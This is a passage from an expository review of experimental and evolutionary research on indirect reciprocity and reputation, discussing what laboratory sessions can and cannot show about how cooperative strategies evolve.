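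The second measure, the link between cooperation and earnings, matters more to the evolutionary models because cooperative strategies can spread only if they earn more. Records strengthened this link in six of eight comparisons with random partners, which could easily be chance. They also strengthened it in 12 of the 15 comparisons with chosen partners that remained after Tsvetkova excluded eight from groups in which almost everyone cooperated.

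These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because several comparisons share a control group. For example, four of the eight comparisons with random partners come from two experiments by Bolton and colleagues, which have only two control conditions between them. A stronger link also does not mean that cooperators earned more than defectors. In Tsvetkova's own simulations with random partners, records usually made defection less profitable without making cooperation the better choice.

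### What a laboratory session cannot show

A session lasts an hour or two, with the same people throughout. They arrive with habits from outside the laboratory and adjust them to the game. In the models, strategies spread through reproduction or copying, which can be much slower. Nowak and Sigmund's first run took 166 generations to settle on one strategy.

Changes in behavior within a session can resemble evolution but have another cause. Cooperation in Budapest declined after round 6, as it would if defectors were invading, but it would also decline if people who cooperate only when others do became disappointed, even if nobody compared earnings or copied anyone.

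The payoff differences that drive the models are often far too small for an experiment to detect. Among Berger's tolerant discriminators, unconditional cooperators earned only about 0.3% less than the others. In London, individual earnings averaged £10.28 with a standard deviation of £3.55, largely because of luck in the assignment of roles. With that much variation, an experimenter would need nearly 20,000 people using each of two strategies to have an 80% chance of detecting even a 1% difference in earnings. Slow drift among cooperators, which lets defectors return in many of the models, would be even harder to observe.

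In laboratory games, players also tend to start with clean records and finish at the same time. In theory, image scoring lasts best under these conditions, so students' use of it does not show that it would survive in a population that people enter and leave at different times.

Some researchers connect the two approaches by putting the behaviour they measure into an evolutionary model. Yamamoto and colleagues took the rule from their scenario study and let eight strategies compete under it, one for each way of deciding whether to help good, neutral and bad recipients. The benefit of help was three times its cost, help failed 2% of the time, and random newcomers kept arriving. Unconditional defectors spread first. Players who helped only neutral recipients then replaced them, and cooperation rose to about a third. Players who helped only good recipients came next. Finally, those who helped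 both good and neutral recipients took over, and cooperation became nearly complete.

Without errors or newcomers, the strategy of helping only neutral recipients is evolutionarily stable, so a population can remain at one third cooperation. The model also assumes that everyone judges by the same rule and agrees on every reputation. It shows that cooperation can evolve once people share this rule, but not whether the rule could displace others or persist when people privately disagree about reputations.

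In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) first calculated which strategies could persist in an evolutionarily stable population and then ran an experiment, in which more than 75% of participants used strategies from the predicted set. Several strategies coexist in each of their cooperative equilibria, which fits the repeated finding that some people consider only actions while others also consider the recipient. But participants brought these strategies to the experiment, so the match is at best indirect evidence about how the mixture arose.
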